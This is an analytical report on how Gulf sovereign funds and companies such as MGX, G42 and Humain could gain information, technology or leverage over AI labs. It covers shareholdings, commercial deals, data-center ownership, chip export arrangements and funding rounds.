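An investor that cannot outvote a lab's leaders may still learn things outsiders don't know, and its government may get something useful from the lab. Access can be divided into three kinds. Company information means accounts, plans and reports of safety incidents. Technical information means model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and capabilities the lab has not released. Products and services are what the lab sells to the investor's government and its companies.

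A lab's products, its company information, and its model weights or training methods usually come through different contracts. Gulf states have openly bought products from the labs, and MGX has probably received some company information. No public evidence shows that a Gulf fund has obtained weights or training methods by owning shares.

### Information rights

Shareholders in a private company are automatically entitled to very little information. Delaware law lets them ask for certain records, such as board minutes and annual accounts, but they must give a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and may have to sue. Companies often ask investors to give up this right.

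*With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead*, a TechCrunch article republished by Powered by AI, explains that in practice startups tell their direct investors more than they tell the public. The National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, publishes a model contract that many startups adapt. It gives investors with stakes above an agreed size the annual and quarterly accounts and the next year's budget. These investors can also visit the company and question its executives, but the company may withhold anything it reasonably considers a trade secret.

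An investor with those rights at OpenAI would know how fast the company was spending its cash. It would not get weights or training code, and the model contract does not require a company to tell investors about safety incidents.

A board observer would see more, because board papers could include launch plans and reports of serious security failures as well as finances. A company can usually ask an observer to leave while the board discusses legal advice, trade secrets or a conflict of interest. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024.

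An investor with a purely financial stake can make money without reading board papers. Google is the best example. Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 cap table* cites court disclosures, reported in early 2025, showing that Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic with no voting rights, board seat or board observer.

But Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. Google presumably has to see revenue figures to apply those targets, so a commercial contract can give an investor information that its shares do not.

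Anthropic's investors' rights agreement, still private in early October 2026, became public later that month as one of the 33 exhibits to its stock market filing. Anthropic also filed its trust and founder agreements. Outsiders can now check what investors were promised as a group, but Rijo found large parts of the commercial contracts blacked out under a rule that lets companies omit confidential terms they consider immaterial.

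Anthropic's listing also limits what it can now tell MGX. American rules bar a listed company from giving selected shareholders important non-public information unless they agree to keep it confidential, and a shareholder who has such information can't legally trade on it. A fund that wants to be free to sell a $25 billion stake therefore has a good reason not to ask for it. The bar on selective disclosure also covers SpaceX, but not OpenAI while it is private.

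### One fund, three rivals

MGX owns shares in three companies that compete for the same customers, staff and investors. Suppose OpenAI told its investors in confidence that it would halve its prices in two months. A fund that knew this could demand a lower price for shares in Anthropic's next round, or warn Anthropic. Using the information in its own negotiations seems the more likely abuse, because it would be hard to detect and would not damage the value of the fund's OpenAI shares.

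At a meeting in October 2026, MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI, Varghese reported. This is poor evidence that they had seen private accounts, because OpenAI's figures often leak. That autumn, Gulf News reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. The meeting shows that the same directors consider the two rivals together. One of the directors, Peng Xiao, runs G42, which builds its own AI models and sells OpenAI's.

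OpenAI tried to limit this sort of overlap during its $6.6 billion round in October 2024 by asking investors not to back Anthropic, xAI, the search company Perplexity or Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. The Information attributed this to two people with direct knowledge, one of whom said investors had no contractual duty to comply and faced no penalty. According to a press report republished by OODA Loop, heavy demand for the shares let OpenAI ask for such unusual terms. Venture investors said companies rarely insist on exclusivity.

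The request became an issue in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which xAI alleged that OpenAI had barred its investors from funding competitors. In a sworn declaration, Altman said he had never told investors that backing xAI would stop them investing in OpenAI (Foretek, 2025, *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*). TechCrunch later reported that Altman also acknowledged in the declaration that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors. He called this standard in the industry.

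The judge refused Musk's request for an injunction in March 2025. xAI had relied on news articles and admitted that it could not produce a declaration from any investor, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. This lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that there was a ban, but a weaker reason to doubt that OpenAI made a request, since an investor who hoped to buy more OpenAI shares had little reason to testify against the company.

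MGX joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024 and xAI's two months later. If OpenAI made the same request of MGX, the fund soon ignored it and kept buying OpenAI shares without any visible penalty.

Whether MGX lost access to any of OpenAI's information is not public. Under the rule Altman described, that would depend on whether MGX's stakes in xAI and later Anthropic counted as passive. The "purely financial" terms that Amodei wanted for Gulf investors would therefore deny MGX access to Anthropic's secrets but help it keep its access to OpenAI's.

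The usual contract language might not treat MGX as a competitor either. The model contract lets a company deny information to competitors, but it normally exempts a financial investor that owns less than about 20% of a rival and can't appoint any of its directors. MGX owns only about 2% of Anthropic. A lawyer might argue that G42, which has the same chairman, makes the whole group a competitor. OpenAI has not said whether its contracts address this.

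MGX is not the only investor backing rival labs. Powered by AI counted at least a dozen OpenAI investors that also own part of Anthropic. Most of them are venture firms, whereas MGX has a sister company, G42, that builds AI models and a chairman who runs a country's national security. For MGX, the conflict of interest between the labs and G42 may be more serious than the one between rival labs.

### Technical information

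A lab can choose to give an investor access to its technology by contract. An October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft had been OpenAI's largest backer and main computing supplier for years, and other shareholders did not get those rights by buying the same stock. No Gulf fund has announced a similar arrangement.

Abu Dhabi's government has come closer to the technology as a customer. Its new service for checking permits runs on chips in data centers inside the UAE, using what *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls OpenAI's local inference service. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. A model's weights must be loaded onto the chips that run it, so some OpenAI weights are almost certainly in the country. Encryption and access controls can stop a data center's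 owner from reading the weights, but the public can't tell how well OpenAI has implemented these protections.

Buying shares would be an inefficient way to steal a model's weights. Biddle cites Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, whose research placed Sheikh Tahnoon at the center of several hacking and surveillance operations. A state with those abilities could try to break into a lab or recruit one of its employees without first buying a 2% stake.

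### What Gulf governments have bought

The National's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI teams up with Abu Dhabi's G42* (2023) described a partnership announced in October 2023, five months before the emirate launched its MGX fund. G42 evidently did not need MGX, its sister company, to own OpenAI shares in order to become OpenAI's partner.

| Date | OpenAI's dealings with the UAE | MGX's purchases of OpenAI shares |
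|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Partnership with G42 | |
| Oct 2024 | | $6.6bn round |
| Mar 2025 | | $40bn round |
| May 2025 | Stargate UAE data center announced | |
| Sept 2025 | Altman meets the UAE's president | |
| Oct 2025 | | $6.6bn secondary purchase |
| Nov 2025 | Business customers can store data in the UAE | |
| Feb 2026 | Reports of a UAE version of ChatGPT | |
| Mar 2026 | | $122bn round |
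| Nov 2026 | Four agreements with Abu Dhabi bodies | |

*UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025), on the UAE President's website, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon attended the September 2025 meeting. MGX bought more shares the next month, but the timing is weak evidence of a link because MGX invested so often. The longest gap between the four purchases in the table was seven months, so any event between the first and last fell within three and a half months of a purchase.

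A November 2025 change lets companies keep their OpenAI data in the Emirates (Cabral 2025, *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users*). This can help them comply with local rules, but it also puts the stored data within reach of Emirati courts and police. That risk is different from the government learning OpenAI's secrets.

OpenAI signed the four agreements on November 2, 2026, after Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince:

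- The Abu Dhabi government uses OpenAI's models to check permit and certificate applications against its rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions.
- Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks.
- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE for five years.
- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's platform for coordinating AI agents across its operations, in what MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026) describes as a multi-year partnership.

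The permit project grew out of the government's partnership with OpenAI, which began early in the year, according to a senior official cited in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026).

G42 or its subsidiary is a party to three of the four agreements, which makes G42 an important distributor of OpenAI's products. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, one of OpenAI's larger financial investors. No published term makes investment a condition of these deals, but a written condition would be unnecessary, because Tahnoon could consider how OpenAI had treated G42 when MGX next decided whether to buy shares.

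xAI's Saudi business has the clearest link to an investment. In November 2025, xAI and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, agreed to build data centers and make xAI's chatbot, Grok, available across the kingdom. Three months later, Humain bought its stake in xAI and described the purchase as building on that partnership. Humain's description links the two deals but doesn't show that either depended on the other.

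Anthropic has announced no comparable national deal with Abu Dhabi. Biddle found from internet address records that G42 and MGX had both configured their systems to let staff use Anthropic tools such as Claude. Such records suggest that a company has set up accounts, but don't show how many people use them or for what. Anthropic declined to comment. Ordinary commercial access would fit Amodei's plan to do business in the region and would give G42 nothing that other customers lack.

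### The UAE version of ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). This version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI officials confirmed that it was for government use, but the claim about its political line comes only from that one unnamed person.

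OpenAI would further train an existing model on examples of the behavior it wants, because training a new one from scratch would cost too much. The standard ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE. Where Emirati law prohibits content, OpenAI planned to tell users that a restriction applied.

OpenAI published its rules for local versions, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the day Albergotti's story appeared. Under these rules, some limits apply to every deployment. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them for large-scale manipulation. These limits come from the "red-line principles" in the *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave.

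OpenAI makes stronger promises about products it provides directly to consumers. Local versions of these products may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and users must be able to see when something has been removed to meet a legal requirement. A tool that G42 supplies to civil servants may not count as such a product. If it doesn't, a chatbot could be allowed to give only the government's position on a regional war, even if that would break OpenAI's rules for consumer products.

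The surveillance rule may be harder to enforce, because a model that summarizes residents' complaints can also search them for dissent, and the supplier can tell which is happening only if it can see enough of the customer's activity. Biddle quotes a former G42 engineer's claim, first made to WIRED and not independently confirmed, that AI analyzed all ToTok messages and calls for what the government considered suspicious.

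Investment was probably not a condition of getting a local version. OpenAI was already piloting one for students in Estonia, whose government is not among its announced investors, and wanted ten national or regional projects in the first phase of its program for governments. It is less clear whether an investor gets more permissive rules. Albergotti noted that Altman was seeking another $50 billion at the time and that the UAE might again be crucial. Researchers could test this by asking the Estonian and Emirati versions the same political questions, if OpenAI let them use both.

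### G42 and third countries

In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies, including the telecoms group Huawei, and that officials feared the firm could pass American technology to China. In January 2024 the chair of a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. G42 denied the committee's allegations.

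G42 says it has sided with the United States over China. Xiao announced in late 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware, and in February 2024 it said its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm also chaired by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund's Chinese portfolio. If so, he remained connected to those holdings after the sale.

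When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and the two companies signed a security agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that the UAE would align its national security rules with those of the United States and prevent the diversion of American technology. That November the department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

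The approval is decent evidence that officials considered the remaining risk acceptable, but weaker evidence that the risk was gone, because they also wanted Emirati investment and chip sales. Outsiders have not seen the full security agreement or the reports that G42 must file.

Chips are the easiest thing to track, because an inspector can count them. Access to a model is harder to track, because a distributor could open an account for a front company, or a customer could train a cheaper copy on the model's answers. Under the five-year deal with Inception42, OpenAI may have to rely on G42 to know who the final customers are. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by groups from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. That rule wouldn't exclude G42, and wouldn't by itself stop G42 from sharing what it learned. No public evidence shows that G42 has passed an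 American lab's model to China.

### Limits a lab can set

A lab can restrict all three kinds of access, but outsiders can verify only some of the restrictions.

| Limit | How it works | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Contract exclusions | The investor gets no board papers, observer or technical information | Read Anthropic's filed agreement; for OpenAI, wait for a listing or a court case |
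| Separated teams | Fund staff who see one lab's information do not work on its rivals | Compare the names on each deal; ask for an outside audit |
| Recusal | People who raise money from a fund stay out of decisions about selling to its government | See who signs both kinds of deal; ask for a published policy |
| Security controls | Staff and partners can reach only the systems they need | Read published standards and independent test results |
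| Equal terms | Investors' governments get the same products and rules as other customers | Compare contracts and test the national versions |

Contract exclusions are the easiest safeguard to verify and probably the most useful against a passive shareholder. They do little to limit what a customer learns, because a customer's access comes from a separate contract. A lab that wants to limit what Abu Dhabi learns has to read its agreements with MGX, Mubadala and G42 together, including any side letters.

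Separated teams would help less at MGX than at an ordinary investment bank. Junior staff can work on different labs without sharing files, but their reports go to the same chief executive and board. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so the separation would include the chairman only if he stayed out of one company's business.

Recusal poses a similar problem at OpenAI because Altman has regularly visited the UAE to raise money since 2023 and was there to sign the November agreements. OpenAI could have someone else, preferably with no role in fundraising, approve the content rules for a national model. Showing an outside auditor a written record of who approved them would be more convincing than a general promise of independence.

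Security controls depend less on anyone's good intentions. In May 2025 Anthropic described limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take about 23 days, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic did not claim that its protections at the time would stop a capable government that specifically targeted it.

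Giving all customers the same terms is the best check on favors, since a favor is something other customers don't get. A lab could publish its standard contract for governments and list every exception, leaving out prices. If the UAE's exceptions matched those given to countries that own no shares in the lab, it would be much harder to suspect that MGX's money had bought them.

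## Influence through data-center ventures

Labs train and run their models in data centers, and Gulf funds and state companies own parts of several. A lab may therefore depend on a Gulf government for computing power even if it offers Gulf governments the same products and terms as other customers.

Owning part of a data center can give an investor more leverage than a small shareholding in a lab, because the computers inside depend on the data center's owner for space and power every day. If the owner stops providing them, the computers stop running. Amodei's 2025 message to Anthropic's staff drew a similar distinction between accepting investment and building data centers in the Gulf.

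### What each role lets an investor do

| Role | What it can withhold, delay or reprice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equity partner | Money for expansion; its vote on budgets and new leases | The other owners can outvote it |
| Landlord | Renewal of the lease and room to grow; the next rent | The lease, and courts that enforce it |
| Lender | New loans; patience if a borrower breaks the loan's terms; the next interest rate | The borrower can refinance elsewhere |
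| Customer | Its next order, or the price it will pay | The lab's other customers |
| Host state | Electricity, permits, visas and physical access | Its own need for American chips |

A Gulf state's influence over a data center depends more on where the site is than on the exact percentage its fund owns. A government that hosts the site and controls the grid can cut the power within hours, regardless of the lease terms. A fund that owns part of a building in Virginia has only its contractual rights, and an American court would also enforce the tenant's rights.

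One government can also hold several roles at once. Abu Dhabi was already a customer and shareholder of OpenAI and the host of one of its data centers when OpenAI signed its November 2026 agreements with the emirate's government and companies. Regional funds were reportedly discussing another investment in OpenAI at the time of the signing (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

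### The main ventures

Companies measure a data center's size by how much power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Venture | Gulf role | Size and status | Who operates it | Who decides who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, United States | MGX: founding equity investor | $500bn plan; first site running since 2025 | Oracle, at the first site | OpenAI is the intended user |
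| Stargate UAE | G42: builder and owner; UAE: host | 1 GW, $30bn; first 200 MW due in 2026 | OpenAI and Oracle | The operators, within American rules |
| Aligned Data Centers | MGX: co-owner | 51 campuses; sale closed July 2026 | Aligned | Aligned, when it signs leases |
| Campus AI, France | MGX: co-owner | Up to 3 GW; planned | Not announced | The owners, with priority for Mistral |
| Humain and xAI, Saudi Arabia | Humain: partner; Saudi Arabia: host | 500 MW; announced November 2025 | Humain and xAI, under the plan | Terms not public |

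**Stargate in the United States.** OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a company that would build American data centers for it. OpenAI named SoftBank, Oracle, MGX and itself as the initial equity investors but didn't disclose MGX's share in the announcement. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

OpenAI has since used the Stargate name for many projects with different owners, so MGX's founding role doesn't show which buildings it partly owns. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its financial partners put up the buildings. Oracle leased them and installed the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power. MGX has no known role at the site, but Abu Dhabi has an indirect link to it through Mubadala, whose asset-management arm helped lead a $1.38 billion funding round for Crusoe in October 2025.

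MGX seems to have little leverage over the American project. It could decline to fund new sites, but SoftBank, banks and other lenders have supplied far more of the money.

G42 is building the **Stargate UAE** cluster through its data-center company Khazna, in which MGX owns shares. The cluster is the first phase of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus, American companies operate the data centers, and the computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.

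Construction began in 2025, and G42 expected the first 200 MW to come online in 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 MW for the same year, perhaps because it counts the whole campus.

The UAE government's greatest leverage over the campus is electricity. At full size, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). No tenant could arrange that much power without the state. During a summer shortage, even a friendly government might have to choose between powering the campus and powering households.

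War has also changed the plan. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the rest would probably be spread across several sites, some underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

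BlackRock, its infrastructure business Global Infrastructure Partners, Microsoft and MGX founded the AI Infrastructure Partnership in September 2024. They aimed to raise $30 billion from investors and to reach $100 billion with borrowing. Nvidia and xAI joined in 2025, which made xAI, a frontier lab, a partner in a group that could lease data centers to it.

The group's largest purchase is Aligned Data Centers, an American company that builds and runs sites for other firms. MGX, Global Infrastructure Partners and the partnership together bought all of its equity, according to Telecompaper's *AIP, MGX and BlackRock's GIP complete Aligned Data Centers acquisition*, which lists over 6.4 GW of capacity. That total includes sites still to be built. Dina (2026), in *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal*, called it the largest data-center deal ever. The deal's $40 billion enterprise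 value includes the company's debt, so the buyers paid less than that for the shares. They committed another $5 billion for expansion, according to Rahman (2026), *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*.

MGX's share of Aligned and the full list of Aligned's tenants are not public. MGX would probably need its partners' support to change a lease. It could have more influence over who gets the next building, because no tenant has rights to it yet. MGX might prefer a lab it has invested in, but Microsoft and xAI need computing power themselves, and BlackRock's clients want the highest reliable rent.

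Aligned is only part of MGX's infrastructure business. MENA Startup Digest reported that the capacity contracted by MGX's portfolio companies should pass 8 GW by the end of 2026. Much of that capacity belongs to MGX's co-investors, and some of it is for customers that aren't AI labs.

MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and the French AI lab Mistral announced Campus AI, a 1.4 GW data-center campus near Paris, in May 2025. Varghese reported that MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral now plan up to 3 GW, with priority access for Mistral. This gives Mistral first claim on capacity that the owners might otherwise rent to a higher bidder. The value of that access depends on unpublished terms, such as the price and how long Mistral has to accept an offer of space.

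Mistral could become more dependent on a site co-owned by MGX than any of the three American labs is, because 3 GW would be a lot of computing capacity for a company its size. Mistral has two protections that a tenant in Abu Dhabi lacks. The site is in France, under French law, and one of the co-owners belongs to the French state, which wants Mistral to succeed.

**Humain and xAI.** In November 2025, Humain and xAI agreed to build data centers, including a 500 MW site in Saudi Arabia. Neither company has announced that the site is running. In October 2026, Humain expanded a deal with Nvidia by 84 MW, including 50 MW for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer is unnamed, so the report is not evidence of progress for xAI. Even if the customer is xAI, 50 MW is a tenth of the site's planned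 capacity.

The following month Humain signed financing deals worth $667 million with Infra, a state infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). A lab that rents from Humain therefore depends on one government, which owns Humain, lends to it, and supplies permits and power. The lab has little of the protection that a tenant of Aligned would get from disagreement among Aligned's owners.

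### Investment in exchange for chips

The UAE needs American chips to fill its data centers, and the US government has tied access to those chips to Emirati investment in the United States. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE.

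Taken literally, the wording requires Emirati support for at least 5 GW in the United States to match a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The words "invest in" could cover buying existing sites, and "finance" could cover a loan. If Aligned's American sites count in full, MGX may have met much of the target by joining the purchase of an existing company. The US government has not published how it counts partial ownership.

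The evidence that each shipment of chips depends on a matching investment comes from later reporting, not from the White House text. In October 2025, the US approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE. An American official said the licenses followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a reciprocal amount, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). The Straits Times also described investing in Stargate's American sites and cutting AI ties with China as part of what the UAE gave in return for chips.

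MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* cited reports that the UAE might import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Official approvals have been smaller. In November 2025 Humain got the same allowance as G42, up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent each, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of chips had reached the UAE.

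In July 2026 the Commerce Department made access easier. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the official rule, which lets approved organizations receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

- Approved American companies include OpenAI and xAI, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic is not on the list, which fits Amodei's opposition to building there but doesn't show whether the company asked to be included.
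- UAE government agencies are approved, but state-owned companies are not.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42 are approved until April 6, 2027. After that they must apply again unless they have become American companies.
- MGX is not on the list, but the department intends to look favorably on license applications that involve it.

The rule sets no investment quota, but the 2025 commitment has already given Emirati funds a diplomatic reason to own American data centers, in addition to any profit. US policy has therefore encouraged the co-ownership that could give Abu Dhabi leverage over American labs.

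The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced a general Saudi pledge to invest $600 billion in the United States. No published Saudi commitment is known to match data centers at home with data centers in the United States, as the Emirati one does.

### Losing a tenth of a lab's computing power

An example with invented numbers shows how much the notice period matters. A lab spends $40 billion a year on computing, including $4 billion at a site that a Gulf fund partly owns. The lab uses 60% of its computing to serve customers and 40% for research and training. Each dollar spent on computing for customers brings in $2 of revenue.

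Suppose the lab gets 30 days' notice that it will lose the site. It can replace half the capacity immediately, at double the price, but has to wait a year for the rest. With two years' notice, it can replace everything on time for 10% more than it paid before. Moving costs $0.2 billion in either case.

| Cost in the first year after the site closes | 30 days' notice | Two years' notice |
|---|---|---|
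| Higher price for replacement computing | $2.0bn | $0.4bn |
| Lost revenue, minus rent no longer due | $2.0bn | $0 |
| Moving | $0.2bn | $0.2bn |
| **Total** | **$4.2bn** | **$0.6bn** |

The same site gives its owner seven times as much leverage when the lab has 30 days to respond as when it has two years. The owner could use that leverage without closing the site, by demanding a higher rent. With 30 days' notice, the lab would be better off paying up to $4.2 billion extra for a year, which would roughly double the rent, than leaving. With two years to prepare, it would refuse an increase of more than 15%.

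The lab might protect its customers and cut research instead. The missing half of the site is 5% of all the lab's computing but 12.5% of its research computing. A training run that takes 90 days on all the research chips would then take about 103. If the lab could replace none of the site's computing, research would lose a quarter of its computing and the same run would take 120 days. A lab in a close race might fear that delay more than the lost revenue.

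Closing the site would also lose the owners $1 billion in rent if they found a new tenant in three months, or $4 billion if it stood empty for a year. The threat is more believable when computing is scarce than when it is plentiful, because in a shortage the owners can quickly find a new tenant while the lab struggles to find a replacement.

A fund that owned a third of the site would bear only a third of the lost rent. Its partners would bear the rest without getting whatever political favor the fund wanted, so they would have good reason to vote against giving up the rent.

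By comparison, a fund that sold its 2% stake in the lab would not deprive the lab of computing power or cash. The sale might lower the share price, but the lab could keep training its models and serving its customers.

### What limits the owner's power

Losing access to one data center does less harm to a lab that can move its work elsewhere. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy computing from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, among others. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity that year. The first 200 MW at Stargate UAE, even if OpenAI used all of it, would equal about a tenth of its 2025 capacity and a smaller share of what it has now. The full 1 GW could matter more, depending on how fast OpenAI's other capacity grows. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and has announced no data center in the Gulf.

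A lab can be more dependent on one landlord than its list of suppliers suggests, because several suppliers might rent from the same company. A lab that buys from two cloud companies could be relying on Aligned for both. To find out, it would have to ask each supplier who owns the buildings.

Leases for large data centers commonly run for ten years or more. A landlord can't normally end one because it dislikes a tenant's policies, so a case in which the tenant gets two years' notice is closer to an ordinary commercial dispute. The lease can also require the landlord to give warning before a sale, or give the tenant a right to extend. A tenant that owns its chips, as is common at sites like Aligned's, can move them to another building.

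A sudden loss is more likely to come from something outside the lease, such as a power cut, a government order or an attack. Amazon had no reason to fear its landlord, but its services in the region were still disrupted in September 2026, six months after the Iranian strikes, which a contract couldn't protect it from.

**American operators.** OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run the computers at Stargate UAE, so G42 should have no routine ability to read a model or give the site's computing capacity to someone else. This arrangement helps guard against spying and unauthorized customers, but it offers much less protection if the UAE blocks road access to the site or cuts its power.

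The US government also restricts who can use the chips. According to the embassy's account, G42 is testing a system that would let American partners see in real time what work runs on American chips in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a license when overseas data centers supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. These measures limit G42's choice of customers but don't stop it from favoring one American lab over another.

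A lab can run older or smaller models in the Gulf and keep its most valuable model weights elsewhere. This limits what a government could obtain by seizing the site. It also reduces the host's leverage if the site serves only regional customers, because the lab's main research can continue without it. But a site without the newest models is less useful to both the lab and the host, and customers such as the UAE government may press for them. OpenAI has not published a list of models it will never run at Stargate UAE.

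### The owner needs its tenant too

People who doubt that data centers give Gulf states much leverage point out that G42 needs OpenAI at least as much as OpenAI needs G42. A $30 billion cluster built for AI has few possible tenants. If investors expected an 8% annual return, an idle site would cost them $2.4 billion a year in forgone returns. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah noted in September 2026 that the region's projects depend on international partners such as OpenAI. The war makes those partners harder to replace because any new tenant would have to accept the risk of missile attacks.

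G42 also needs the US government's continued permission to buy AI chips. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to keep its access to chips after April 2027, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which cites Bloomberg. If G42 shut out an American lab for political reasons, the US government could refuse the next shipment. This gives the government a strong position because AI chips become outdated within a few years and data centers need a steady supply of new ones.

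This is a good argument against expecting a sudden, open threat from Abu Dhabi, at least while the UAE wants to expand, but a weaker one against expecting small requests. An owner can ask for a softer content rule or a better price for a state customer without risking a $30 billion project, and the lab may agree because arguing would be more trouble than giving in. Abu Dhabi can also tolerate losses that would ruin a normal landlord, since the $2.4 billion is less than 0.2% of the more than $1.5 trillion that its sovereign funds manage.

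Bargaining power also shifts from the lab to the data-center owner over time. Before G42 finishes a building, OpenAI can threaten to go elsewhere and leave G42 with the construction costs. Once OpenAI has moved its equipment and customers in, leaving becomes harder. A lab should therefore settle notice periods, rights to extra space and the removal of its chips before it moves in. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI is in the best position to do this for the 800 MW planned beyond the first 200 MW.

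## Influence through the next funding round

A sovereign fund that buys shares in a lab loses bargaining power once the lab has the money, unlike the owner of a data center, who gains it once a lab has moved in. The fund regains some only if the lab hopes it will invest again. In his 2025 message, Amodei worried about the soft power that this hope creates.

### What a lab loses if an investor stays away

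A lab should be willing to concede roughly as much as the investor's absence would cost it. Part of that cost is the hole left in the lab's budget:

gap = investor's planned contribution − extra money others would add − cash the lab can spare

The following example uses invented numbers, with an investor that planned to supply a third of the round.

| | Round | Investor's part | Others would add | Spare cash | Gap |
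|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $30bn | $10bn | $4bn | $1bn | $5bn |
| Twice the need | $60bn | $20bn | $4bn | $1bn | $15bn |
| More willing investors | $30bn | $10bn | $8bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Larger reserve | $30bn | $10bn | $4bn | $6bn | None |

Doubling the need triples the gap, because the lab's reserve and the other investors' extra money stay the same.

A lab that can replace a departing investor may still have to accept a lower price. Suppose a lab wants to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, and an $8 billion investor drops out. Others will replace it, but only at a valuation of $1 trillion. The lab then has to sell 1.96% of itself instead of 1.57%, which costs its existing shareholders about $4 billion. A lower price also reduces the value of employees' shares and gives investors a lower reference price when the company lists.

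If a fund that bought into every earlier round skips the next one, other investors may wonder whether it knows of a problem with the lab. This can give the fund more leverage than its money alone.

### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, though some investors put the original price at $1.5 trillion. In early October, MGX was discussing a syndicate of Emirati funds that might contribute up to $10 billion, with BlackRock investing alongside it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. The full $10 billion would be a third of the round but about 0.7% of the company ($10 billion out of $1.43 trillion). The funds could therefore have more influence through OpenAI's need to fill the round than through their votes.

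Stanciuc reported that OpenAI had no lead investor to negotiate with and presented $1.4 trillion as a fixed price. A fixed price can protect a lab because no single investor can bargain over the terms, but only if enough investors accept it.

Too few did, so OpenAI cut its target to at most $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that investors were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and how quickly it was spending. In September, OpenAI also reported annualized revenue of $50 billion to them, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Enthusiasm for AI companies in general was fading at the same time.

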